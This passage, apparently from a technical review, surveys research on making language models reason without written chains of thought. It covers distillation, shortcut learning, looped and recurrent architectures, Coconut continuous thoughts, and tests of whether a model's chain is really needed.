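A simpler approach skips the gradual deletion. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had the model Llama-2-70B-chat answer questions with a slow method, threw the working away and kept mainly the answers on which repeated attempts agreed. They then trained the same model to give those answers at once. They tried four slow methods:

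- Rephrase and Respond, in which the model rewrites the question before answering it;
- System 2 Attention, in which it first removes opinions and irrelevant details from the question;
- Branch-Solve-Merge, in which it judges two replies by listing criteria, scoring each one separately and averaging the scores;
- ordinary chain of thought.

| Slow method | Task | Direct answer | Slow method | Direct answer after training |
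|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond | Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Rephrase and Respond | Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| System 2 Attention | Questions with a misleading opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | Agreeing with human judges | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Chain of thought | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

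The retrained model beat the slow method on three of the five tasks. Keeping only consistent answers helped but wasn't essential. Without that filter, the retrained model still reached 87.5% on the last-letters task and 78.6% on the questions with a misleading opinion. On the last-letters task, training on the model's own direct answers, filtered the same way, raised accuracy to 69.5%, so part of the gain came from practice on the task. Retraining saved the most tokens on Branch-Solve-Merge, where 4 replaced about 2,100.

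Branch-Solve-Merge and the last-letters task need little serial depth. In Branch-Solve-Merge, the model can score the criteria in any order or all at once, and in the last-letters task, the last letter of one word doesn't depend on that of another. The steps in school mathematics do depend on one another, and training the chain of thought away failed completely there.

But this failure is weak evidence that the chain was necessary. Yu and colleagues removed the chain all at once and had only 7,461 training problems, with about 43% of the answers wrong. Deng and colleagues had about 378,000 problems, and with that many, even direct training brought the much smaller Mistral 7B to 38%.

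### A shortcut that gets the signs wrong

A model that answers directly may also learn the wrong method. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer network from scratch on problems such as *a* = 6 + 2, *b* = *a* − 3, *c* = 4 + *b*, with all arithmetic modulo 23. They trained it to answer directly from the start, so it never learned to write out a chain of thought.

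When the equations always came in the order of calculation, the network learnt to work through them. It solved every problem with up to five steps, the most it had seen in training, as well as 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven. The researchers traced the intermediate results passing from one equation to the next in successive layers. When they prevented the network from attending to earlier equations, it lost the ability completely.

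When the equations came in random order, accuracy on five-step problems was only about 40%. In forward order, it was 92% when no variable came after a minus sign, 20% with one such variable and 4% with two. Problems with no such variable can be solved by a shortcut. In the example above, adding the numbers with their signs in any order, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, gives the answer, 9, without tracking the variables. The shortcut fails if the second equation is *b* = 3 − *a* instead, because the 6 and the 2 must then change sign.

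An exact method avoids this mistake by reversing the sign of a number once for every later equation that subtracts the running result, much as a flip of the three cups reverses later turns. A circuit of constant depth can do this when the equations are in order. If they are jumbled, the network must first follow the letters to find the order. This takes more depth as the problem grows, but it should not have been the obstacle with only five steps.

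Larger models of the time made the same mistake when they had to answer without a chain. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as the number of subtracted variables rose from zero to two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, so the number of steps mattered less than whether the shortcut worked.

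On factual questions, a model can take another shortcut by associating the subject directly with the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes a study in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers excluded such associations.

### More hops, much more data

Finding out who taught Jennifer's instructor takes two look-ups, or hops, and the second depends on the result of the first. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training a network needs before it can answer such questions directly. They invented 500 people connected by 20 relations, trained a small transformer on every individual fact and some of the questions, and tested it on questions it had not seen. The third column gives the smallest amount of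 training they tried that brought accuracy above 80%.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

With half as many training questions, the four-hop network was right only 6% of the time. If each further hop also multiplied the data needed by ten, six hops would take 200 million questions. A model that writes down the name it finds at each hop needs to learn only the individual facts and how to look them up.

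More hops seem to require more training data because there are more ways to combine relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for the network to learn four-hop questions, even though it still had to combine four facts. Starting with two-hop questions and moving on to harder ones greatly reduced the amount of data needed, but that amount still grew with the number of hops.

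In the networks that succeeded, the layers found the names one after another. The researchers prove that this kind of look-up needs more layers as the number of hops grows. So these networks still followed the chain step by step, but in their layers instead of in written text, unlike the networks that learnt to add 25 numbers in parallel.

Ordinary text is poor training material for learning to combine facts without written steps. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) summarises earlier research showing that models need practice in combining facts as well as knowledge of each one, and that they struggle when two facts appeared in different paragraphs of the training text. Pan and colleagues report that natural text often contains too few combined facts, but that researchers can add artificial ones.

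### Larger models in 2026

In *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026), researchers took models that read long documents as images, trained them on written reasoning, and then blended weights from this training into the final model. At a blending strength of 0.5, the models wrote out their reasoning and used about 1,640 tokens per answer. At 0.25, they wrote no reasoning and used about 130 tokens, but kept the improvement in performance. The paper does not test other kinds of reasoning. Questions about a document may depend largely on finding the right passage, which a transformer can do in parallel, so the result is weak evidence about long calculations.

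Other work shortens the chain without removing it. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) replaces long written reasoning with a short series of abstract tokens that have no meaning in ordinary language. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) moves written steps into repeated runs through the same layers, so the steps still happen one after another but are no longer written out.

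### Choices in practice

Training a chain away by deleting it from the end worked much worse in multiplication than deleting it from the beginning, and it never succeeded on the counters modulo 3, 5 and 7. Deng and colleagues suspect that the last tokens are harder to replace because they depend on all the earlier ones, and the model has only a few positions left to work them out. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that deleting from the end moves the difficult leap to a different position at every stage, while deleting from the beginning keeps it in the same place. They also tried keeping every second running result, then every third and so on, which worked better than deletion from the beginning in very shallow networks.

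Training also has to delete the written steps slowly, and it may fail anyway. In one test on nine-digit multiplication, one run succeeded and another failed, though they differed only in their random starting point, so it makes sense to plan for several runs. For a given number of weights, a wider network is a better choice than a deeper one, at least on tasks like the counters. More attention heads also helped.

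Removing a longer chain takes more computation. For nine-digit multiplication, removing 246 tokens at eight per round takes 31 rounds of training, each covering 808,000 problems. If processing a token takes three times as much computation in training as in use, the retrained model must answer roughly 50 million questions before it saves as much computation as the training used.

The training data should include the kinds of input that the model will be used on later, such as equations in every order and with variables after minus signs. Accuracy on a separate set of unfamiliar inputs can show when to stop removing steps. If it starts to fall while accuracy on familiar inputs stays high, the model is probably learning a spurious shortcut, and an earlier version that still writes part of its chain may be better.

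Tsilivis and colleagues avoided choosing a single length by training models on a mixture of full, partial and missing chains, with a token in each question that set the length of the answer. The models learnt to answer directly without a schedule of deletions. They could still write the full chain when asked, and did better on unfamiliar inputs when they wrote it.

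## Changing the architecture: loops, hidden steps and recurrent layers

Training can move a written chain of reasoning into a network's layers, but it doesn't add layers. Researchers have therefore also changed the architecture so that a model can do more computation between one written token and the next. Such a model writes less, but it reasons in fewer steps only if the design removes dependent steps. Some designs carry out the same steps without writing them out, though people often describe these models as reasoning in fewer steps too.

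### Running the same layers again

A looped model applies the same block of layers several times before it writes a token. In one design tested in *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), each token's vector first passes through eight ordinary layers. It then passes through a block of twelve layers eight times, with the output of each pass becoming the input to the next. Eight final layers then choose the next token. The model stores 28 layers but runs 8 + 12 × 8 + 8 = 112 layers in series.

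An ordinary transformer with 112 different layers has the same serial depth, so looping saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of serial steps. A model with a fixed number of loops is also still subject to the constant-depth limit on a single pass, and it can get past that limit only if the number of loops increases as the input grows.

Looping can also replace written tokens. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), Kehang Zhou and Pinyan Lu worked out how many tokens it can replace. They started from an earlier proof that a small transformer can imitate any computer program by writing one token for each step of a simple machine. The machine keeps its data in queues, and at every step it takes a symbol from the front of each queue and adds one at the back. Zhou and Lu's looped transformer carries out one machine step per loop and writes a token only after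 *L* loops. With *L* = 3, for example, one pass carries out steps 6, 7 and 8 and the next carries out steps 9, 10 and 11, and the text records only the state after each group of three.

This divides the number of written tokens by *L*, along with the number of earlier positions the model has to look back at. The block still runs the same number of times, and each run needs the previous run's result. Suppose a program takes *t* steps and uses 10,000 memory cells. Ignoring constant factors, one version of the unlooped transformer writes 100*t* tokens. The looped version, with 100 loops per token, writes *t* tokens but still runs its block 100*t* times.

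A transformer's cache stores intermediate results from earlier positions for use at later ones. In this design, each loop at a new position can read only what the same loop stored at earlier positions, so the program's input must be in the right loop's part of the cache before the model starts writing. Zhou and Lu's proof assumes that it is already there. They don't count the computation needed to put it there, and they don't prove that a model reading a prompt in the normal way would store it correctly.

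They also ran no experiments. They suspect that such steps would be hard for a model to learn, because text that records only every hundredth state gives no direct training signal for the 99 states in between.

### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

A written token can carry far less information than the vector used to choose it. The last layer of a model produces a vector, the model uses it to pick one token, and the next pass starts from that token. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each choice carries at most 16 bits. The vector in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers, or about 12,000 bits at 16 bits each.

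*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut that skips the choice of a word. The model feeds its final vector, called a continuous thought, straight back in as if it were the vector of the next word, as *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains. Training starts with written chains of reasoning and, in stages, replaces their steps with continuous thoughts.

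Each continuous thought still takes a full pass through the model and depends on the thoughts before it, so Coconut by itself only moves the chain out of the text. But Hao and colleagues made the stronger claim that one vector can hold several possible next steps at once, which would let the model follow many paths where a written chain has to pick one.

### The argument for many paths in one vector

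Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that this is possible. In their problem, a list of one-way links connects *n* points, and the model has to find out which of two candidates it can reach from a starting point. Suppose the links are R→A, R→B, A→C, B→D and D→E, and the candidates are E and F. A written chain that goes from R to A gets stuck at C and has to go back. The continuous thoughts hold larger and larger sets of points:

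{R} → {R, A, B} → {R, A, B, C, D} → {R, A, B, C, D, E}

Each point *v* has its own vector *u*<sub>*v*</sub>, at right angles to all the others, so a sum of several such vectors still shows which points are in it. If *V*<sub>*c*</sub> is the set of points that can be reached within *c* links, the thought after *c* steps is

*t*<sub>*c*</sub> = (1/√|*V*<sub>*c*</sub>|) Σ<sub>*v* ∈ *V*<sub>*c*</sub></sub> *u*<sub>*v*</sub>

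The square root keeps the vector's length at 1. To produce the next thought, attention finds every link that starts at a point in the set and adds the point where that link ends. A small network then removes the small weights on other points and gives the remaining points equal weight. At the end, the model compares the two candidates with the final vector and chooses the one the vector contains.

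A two-layer transformer can solve the problem this way in *D* thoughts, where *D* is the greatest number of links separating any two connected points. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its steps takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> tokens, where *n* is the number of points. With 1,000 points and *D* = 10, the first approach takes ten thoughts and the second takes roughly a million tokens.

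The comparison overstates the advantage of continuous thoughts. Zhu and colleagues did not prove that written chains need so many tokens, and list whether they do as an open question. Their vectors also need roughly as many entries as there are points. With vectors that wide, a written chain could probably list each newly reached point once, which would take at most *n* tokens.

Even so, the argument shows a saving, because one vector does work at each step that a written chain would have to spread over many tokens. The saving comes entirely from branches, since the *D* steps still follow one another. If the points lie along a single line of 1,000 links, the continuous thoughts have to follow it one link at a time, as a written chain would. *D* is also not the smallest possible depth, since the doubling method for shortest routes would cover those 1,000 links in ten rounds.

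### Testing the claim

To test whether a model would learn this method, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on problems whose answers were three or four links away. With continuous thoughts, it got nearly all of them right. The same network with written chains got about 75%, and a 12-layer network with written chains got 83%. Guessing would get 50%. The continuous thoughts were most similar to the vectors of points the model could have reached by that step, as the theory predicts.

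Models that have already learnt ordinary language behave differently. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) and *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) trained such models with Coconut and then removed the thoughts during testing.

| Model | Task | With thoughts | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, already trained on text (Rizvi-Martel and colleagues) | Following links | 99.0% | 99.0% |
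| SmolLM2-135M, already trained on text (same study) | Following links | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Two layers, trained from scratch (same study) | Following links | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| GPT-2, already trained on text (Aswal and colleagues) | Following links | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-2, already trained on text (same study) | School mathematics | 35.7% | 7.7% |

The language models hardly needed their thoughts on the task that Hao and colleagues designed to require a search. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues checked which point each thought most resembled and found that it was mostly the final answer, from the first thought on. The models had apparently found the answer in one pass and copied it into the later thoughts. The network trained from scratch did depend on its thoughts, which showed several candidates at once. Its score of 13.8% is lower than guessing between two candidates would give, presumably because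 it had learned in training to name a point partway along the path when it had fewer thoughts.

Aswal and colleagues also tested whether the search-like pattern came from feeding vectors back. They trained a control model in the same stages but replaced the thoughts with fixed extra tokens, which a transformer can process all at once. This model showed the same pattern and got 95.4% of the link problems right, so the pattern is not evidence of a step-by-step search.

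In school mathematics, by contrast, the thoughts did matter. The control model reached 26.4%, against 35.7% for Coconut and 41.9% for a model with a written chain. Some of the hidden steps probably build on one another, but the researchers found little sign that a single vector held several candidates. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), Coconut's accuracy in mathematics stayed between 31% and 33% as the number of thoughts rose from 6 to 21. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing the thoughts changed a model's answers very little.

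Ordinary language training may be what prevents a vector from holding several paths, since it rewards a model for favoring one next word. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed equal mixtures of several words into copies of the language model Pythia-1B saved throughout its training. Early copies kept many words as candidates through the last layer, while later copies increasingly narrowed them to a few. The Soft Thinking method feeds an existing model a mixture of words weighted by their probabilities. In QwQ-32B, these mixtures were usually so close to a single word that replacing them with that word made almost no difference.

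Width also matters, as expected if each candidate needs room in the vector. Among networks of about 15 million weights trained from scratch, one with two layers and 768 entries per vector reached 96.0%, while one with twelve layers and 320 entries per vector reached 72.4%.

So far, the evidence for a new kind of step comes from small networks trained from scratch on a single type of puzzle. Hidden steps in a language model also have the drawback that people cannot read them as they read text.

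### Layers that carry a state

Looping adds depth at each position, whereas a recurrent layer adds depth along the text. The recurrent layer processes tokens from left to right, updating a fixed-size state at each one. Attention instead uses all the earlier tokens, so its storage grows with the text.

Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer in several recent models, keeps its state in a grid of numbers *S*. At token *i* it computes a label *k* and a content *v* from the token, both of them vectors, and updates the grid:

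*S*<sub>*i*</sub> = α(*S*<sub>*i*−1</sub> − β(*S*<sub>*i*−1</sub>*k*)*k*<sup>T</sup>) + β*vk*<sup>T</sup>

The bracket removes some or all of what the grid held under the label *k*, and the last term writes *v* in its place. β sets how much the layer replaces, and α sets how much of the older material it keeps. If both are 1, looking up *k* afterwards gives exactly *v*.

Each update only multiplies the old grid by something and adds something. Updates of that form can be combined in pairs, just as two months of interest and deposits in a savings account can be combined into one multiplication and one addition. This design therefore does shorten the chain, because a computer can process a million tokens in about twenty rounds instead of one step per token. However, a layer whose updates were more complicated functions of the state could not use this method.

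The depth of such a layer grows with the length of the text, so the constant-depth limit on attention does not apply to it. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, cites a proof that products of updates of this general kind can track any machine with a fixed number of states, such as the positions of five cups through any number of shuffles. With one update per bit, the restricted updates in common use can't even track whether the number of ones so far is odd.

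### Why a mixture can do without a scratchpad

Some recent models mix recurrent and attention layers. Qwen3-Next, for example, alternates runs of Gated DeltaNet layers with attention layers. Steifer proves that a mixture can solve in one pass a problem that neither kind of layer can solve in one pass alone. The input is a row of bits followed by the number of a position, and the model must determine whether the bit at that position differs from the parity of the whole row. For the row 1011 and position 2, the answer is yes, because the second bit is 0 and the parity is 1 (the row has three ones).

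Attention can easily look up the second bit, but it can't compute the parity of a long row in one pass if each stored value has a fixed number of bits. Without recurrent layers, the model needs a scratchpad of tokens whose length grows at least as fast as some power of the input length.

A DeltaNet layer can keep a running parity, but it reads the row before the question that determines which bit it needs. To answer any possible question, its state must hold at least *n* − 1 bits for a row of *n*. A smaller state loses information the layer may need, and writing more after the question arrives cannot recover it.

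One DeltaNet layer and two attention layers solve the problem with no scratchpad. The recurrent layer computes the parity, and the attention layers fetch the bit. Steifer gives the model each bit twice because the restricted kind of DeltaNet layer needs two updates per bit.

This limit assumes low precision but, unlike most limits on transformers, does not depend on an unproven assumption such as TC0 ≠ NC1. The ordinary transformers that He and colleagues trained could find the parity of up to 256 bits in one pass, so at such lengths a model with attention alone may not need the scratchpad. The proof is more relevant to very long texts, such as a server log from which a program must list everything that happened while a certain user was logged in.

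### What another loop is worth

Running a block of layers four times costs as much computation as running four different blocks. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how much of the benefit remains. They trained 116 models that all ran 20 layers in series. In some models the 20 layers were all different. In the others, the 16 in the middle consisted of a smaller block that ran two, four or eight times. The following formula fits their results:

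loss = *E* + *A*(*N*<sub>once</sub> + *r*<sup>φ</sup>*N*<sub>loop</sub>)<sup>−α</sup> + *BD*<sup>−β</sup>

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *N*<sub>once</sub> is the number of weights outside the loop, *N*<sub>loop</sub> is the number inside it, *r* is the number of loops and *D* is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Looping a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks if φ were 1, and no better than running the block once if φ were 0.

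The measured value was 0.46. Four loops are therefore worth 4<sup>0.46</sup>, or about 1.9, different blocks, but take as much compute as four. A model with 410 million weights and four loops predicts text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

The value of φ depends on the model's design. Better connections between loops raised it to 0.65. Adjusting the weights based on only the last few loops, a common way to save computation in training, lowered it to 0.38. The formula is also about predicting text in general. On mathematical word problems, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models, so their study doesn't establish how much a loop helps with reasoning.

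The table below shows four models from the comparison by Huang and colleagues, all trained on the same 336 billion tokens. MATH500 contains competition math problems, GSM8K contains school math problems, and TriviaQA contains factual questions.

| Model | Layers stored | Layers run | MATH500 | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28 | 28 | 12.8% | 29.1% | 25.2% |
| All layers looped 4 times | 28 | 112 | 20.8% | 55.0% | 28.5% |
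| Middle 12 layers looped 8 times | 28 | 112 | 32.8% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| Ordinary | 112 | 112 | 47.6% | 64.2% | 38.8% |

On school mathematics problems, looping the middle layers gave almost all the benefit of 112 different layers. On questions of fact it gave only a quarter of the benefit, probably because storing facts takes weights and looping adds none. Running more layers in series therefore seems to help a good deal on mathematical tasks, even when the layers are repeated. The 112 different layers still did best on all three tests.

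### A looped model that beat a larger one

In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result. Their model, Loopie, has 20 billion weights, uses about two billion of them for each token, and runs each of its 27 layers twice before going on to the next. They compared it with an ordinary model that has 30 billion weights, uses three billion per token and runs each of its 48 layers once. Loopie did worse at first, overtook the ordinary model after about 600 billion tokens of training, and was still ahead when the comparison ended at 800 billion.

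Gao and colleagues matched the two models by the time each training step took, although they call them compute-matched. They estimate that Loopie does about 1.42 times as much arithmetic in its layers as the other model. It takes the same time because it stores fewer layers, which frees memory on the chips for larger batches of text, and the chips process larger batches more efficiently. The result is useful to someone who pays for hardware by the hour. It doesn't contradict Schwethelm and colleagues, who compared models at equal amounts of arithmetic.

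Loopie runs 54 layers in series, six more than the model it outperformed, so it doesn't reduce the number of sequential steps either. Gao and colleagues stopped at two loops because each further loop improved the model less than using the same computation for new layers would have.

### When more loops make the answer worse

A looped model could in principle run more loops on a harder problem, but some models get worse with extra loops. Ouro-1.4B, which has 1.4 billion weights, was trained with four loops. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ouro's accuracy on GSM8K had fallen 20.47% from its peak by the eighth loop.

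Yang and colleagues studied the cause in a single looped layer that had learnt to add four-digit numbers in four loops. The effect of running more loops depended on where the layer rescaled its vectors. In some designs, the vectors kept growing until they no longer resembled those that occurred in training. In others, they stayed within bounds but settled into a state that gave wrong answers.

To fix this, they vary the number of loops during training and penalise the network if a small change in its state grows from one loop to the next. On the addition task, accuracy then held up however many loops the network ran. For Ouro on GSM8K, the drop in accuracy after eight loops shrank to 8.26%, and peak accuracy rose by 4.01%.

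This kind of stability is a drawback if the aim is a longer calculation. Once the state has settled, further loops don't change it, so they add no useful steps. A network that shrinks small errors in every loop also meets the condition that Gonzalez and colleagues call predictable, and parallel methods can compute a long predictable series in far fewer rounds. A looped model that stays accurate after a hundred loops may therefore have finished its useful computation in the first few.

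### Tiny networks on Sudoku and ARC

Two very small looped networks drew attention in 2025 by solving puzzles that much larger language models of the time failed to solve. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, by Guan Wang and colleagues, has 27 million weights and two looped parts, one of which updates its state less often than the other. After training on about a thousand examples, it solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus and 40% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC, in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and must apply the same change to a new grid.

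Its developers credited the two-part design, which they had modelled on the brain. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, then tested the system and found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well in place of the two parts. An outer loop, in which the network gets its previous answer back and improves it, mattered much more. Training with this loop raised accuracy from 19% to 39%. Much of the score also came from training on the worked examples that come with the test puzzles.

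Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model replaced the two parts with a single two-layer network. It has five million weights and solved 87% of the same Sudokus, while a version with separate networks for the two roles solved 82%. Separate fast and slow states also brought no reliable gain in the larger language models that Huang and colleagues tested. The training method made a bigger difference to the Tiny Recursive Model, which scored 56% when the training signal reached back through only the last step of each round.

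These small networks calculate in many sequential steps. The Tiny Recursive Model runs the equivalent of 42 layers in series in each round of improvement, and it runs up to 16 rounds. It can therefore use up to 672 layers in series on a single Sudoku, several times as many as a large language model uses in one pass.

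## Testing whether the chain has really gone

A model's answer alone doesn't show whether the model skipped the steps, ran them in its layers or learnt a pattern that happens to fit. A tester can separate these cases by giving the model problems with more and more steps and noting where it begins to fail.

### Varying the number of steps

The test has five parts:

1. Choose a task in which the number of steps can change while everything else stays the same.
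2. Make the model answer directly.
3. Plot its accuracy against the number of steps.
4. Repeat the test on inputs unlike those in training.
5. Put the same questions to the same model with a chain of thought.

Suppose each question gives a starting digit and a series of instructions such as "add 4" or "subtract the result from 7". The arithmetic is modulo 10, so 3 − 5 gives 8, and guessing is right 10% of the time. In the familiar questions, only the first instruction may subtract the result from a number. In the unfamiliar ones, about a quarter of the instructions do this, and they can appear anywhere in the series. The percentages below are invented.

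| Model | Questions | 2 steps | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, with a chain | unfamiliar | 99 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 95 |
| A, direct | familiar | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| A, direct | unfamiliar | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| B, direct | familiar | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| B, direct | unfamiliar | 78 | 48 | 22 | 11 | 10 |
| C, direct | familiar | 99 | 99 | 97 | 34 | 10 |
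| C, direct | unfamiliar | 99 | 98 | 96 | 31 | 11 |

Model A seems to have an exact shortcut. Such a shortcut exists for this task because any two neighbouring instructions can be combined into a single instruction that keeps or reverses the running result and then adds a number.

Model B uses a spurious shortcut, adding the numbers with their usual signs, which fails when a later instruction reverses the running result. Tests with only familiar questions could not distinguish it from Model A.

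Model C can do at most about eight steps, whichever questions it is given. The small transformers that He and colleagues trained on five-cup shuffles also had a limit like this, which grew with the number of layers.

Model A could still be like C but with a larger budget, so it is worth testing 64 or 128 steps as well. Longer chains also help show whether the network still works through every step in its layers. If each step takes at least one layer, a 60-layer network might work through 32 steps one after another, but it must combine some steps to handle 500.

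A slow decline suggests occasional mistakes rather than a budget. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time, its accuracy will be about 78% at eight steps, 61% at sixteen and 38% at thirty-two. The fifth part of the test is needed partly because a written chain with the same error rate would decline in the same way, and partly because the model may be unable to do the task at all. When He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models the five-cup problem in words, as a series of rotations, none scored above 7.5% on more than eight rotations even with its full chain, so a low direct score at those lengths is no evidence about the chain.

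With 200 questions at each length, a score of 50% is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. Answers should also be hard to guess. A model that scores 60% on questions with four options may be solving only 47% of them and guessing the rest. Sometimes part of an answer is easy to find and is enough to identify the whole answer. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so if the options for 47 × 86 all end differently, a model can pick 4,042 by working out 7 × 6.

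### Getting a direct answer

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) switched off the reasoning setting of 13 recent language models to get direct answers. They also put ten examples in the prompt, each with a question and only its answer. Where the provider allowed it, they began the model's reply with "Answer:", which made the model very likely to continue with the answer.

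Capping the length of the reply is a looser method. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, allowed 32 tokens for most questions, which leaves little room to write out reasoning but still permits up to 32 forward passes.

A model may score poorly on direct answers only because it has had little training in giving them. Developers train current models to write chains, and Kurtulush lists this as a limitation, because a short cap on output length suppresses that learnt behaviour. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do without a chain.

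Retraining the model to answer directly before testing it can reduce this problem. Kurtulush cites a 2021 experiment in which Karl Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with six billion weights on school mathematics. It solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write out the steps and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer, so lack of practice can't explain the whole loss. But training only on answers doesn't always teach a network to answer directly as well as it could. GPT-2 Small, for example, learnt nine-digit multiplication only when Deng and colleagues gradually deleted its chain.

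A high score on long, unfamiliar problems when answering directly is good evidence that a model can do without its chain of reasoning, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it needs the chain.

### Editing a finished chain

If a model already writes out its chain, a tester can let it finish, alter the chain and make the model answer from the altered version. A study by He and colleagues applied this test to four open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, using competition problems from MATH-500 and two years of AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

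Replacing the chain with filler lowered the four models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the largest, fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 one. Without their chains, the models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, and larger models solved more. But the drop on MATH-500 was about the same at every size, so the larger models relied on the chain for about as many problems as the smaller ones.

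Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The sentences were shuffled only after the model had written them in order. By then one of them usually contained the answer, and the model only had to find it. The result therefore doesn't show that order was unimportant while the model was writing the chain.

Shuffling the tokens reduced accuracy as much as erasing the chain did, to 0% on AIME and 33.3% on MATH-500, although the answer still appeared somewhere in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. He and colleagues explain that the model would have to put the tokens back in order, which takes more serial work than one pass can do. A simpler explanation is that a jumble of tokens contains many numbers and no longer shows which of them is the answer, so even unlimited computation might not recover it. Garbled text may also just confuse a model that has never seen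 any.

He and colleagues also cut chains short. For Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, accuracy followed how often the kept part already contained the answer:

| Part of the chain kept | Answer already there | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

The model apparently could rarely finish the calculation in one pass, even when given three-quarters of the chain. Erasing and shuffling also had much the same effects in 19 further-trained versions of Qwen3 models, some trained with rewards for right answers and some with random rewards.

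As with the small models trained on products, these losses show that the models relied on their chains, but they don't show that the problems required a chain.

### Which tasks gain from a chain

In 2025 Sprague and colleagues published a survey of more than a hundred papers, along with their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions. According to Kurtulush's summary, writing a chain helped mainly in mathematics and symbolic reasoning. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign.

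In their own study, from August 2026, Kurtulush tried to explain such differences by serial depth and sorted five benchmarks into deep, intermediate and shallow. Kurtulush predicted that chains would help a great deal on the deep benchmarks and have no effect or even do harm on the shallow ones. These predictions were registered after some of the data had been collected, including the 7-billion-weight Qwen model's scores on GSM8K and MMLU. The table gives the gain from a chain in percentage points.

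| Benchmark | Expected depth | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | deep | +59.9 | +68.0 | +53.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | deep | +58.6 | +67.5 | +55.4 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | intermediate | +9.1 | −28.7 | +23.2 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | shallow | +2.5 | +4.6 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | shallow | +3.3 | 0.0 | +0.8 |

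The large gains came where Kurtulush expected them, but the predicted harm on MMLU did not appear. The models already scored 82% to 95% on ARC when answering directly, perhaps partly because they had seen the questions in training, so they had little room to improve.

The 7-billion-weight Qwen model lost 28.7 points on HumanEval, and Kurtulush does not explain why. Depth is an unlikely cause, because the direct condition allowed 256 tokens of code, and a program written line by line is a kind of chain. Without a chain, the small model also scored higher than the large one, 74.4% against 62.2%, so something else, such as the format of the replies, may have affected the scores.

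Kurtulush then divided the mathematics problems by their number of steps, estimated from the calculations or equations they contain. These are the results for the 32-billion-weight Qwen model:

| Benchmark | Answer | 1 step | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | direct | 45.5% | 31.0% | 21.7% | 15.4% |
| MATH | with a chain | 88.3% | 88.4% | 85.1% | 82.7% |
| GSM8K | direct | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
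| GSM8K | with a chain | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |

Direct accuracy falls as the number of steps increases, while accuracy with a chain hardly changes. Only 14 of the GSM8K problems had seven or more steps, so 7.1% is a single right answer. The study has a similar breakdown for HumanEval, but the direct scores in it average about 16%, far below the 62.2% in the main results, so it is safer to ignore that breakdown.

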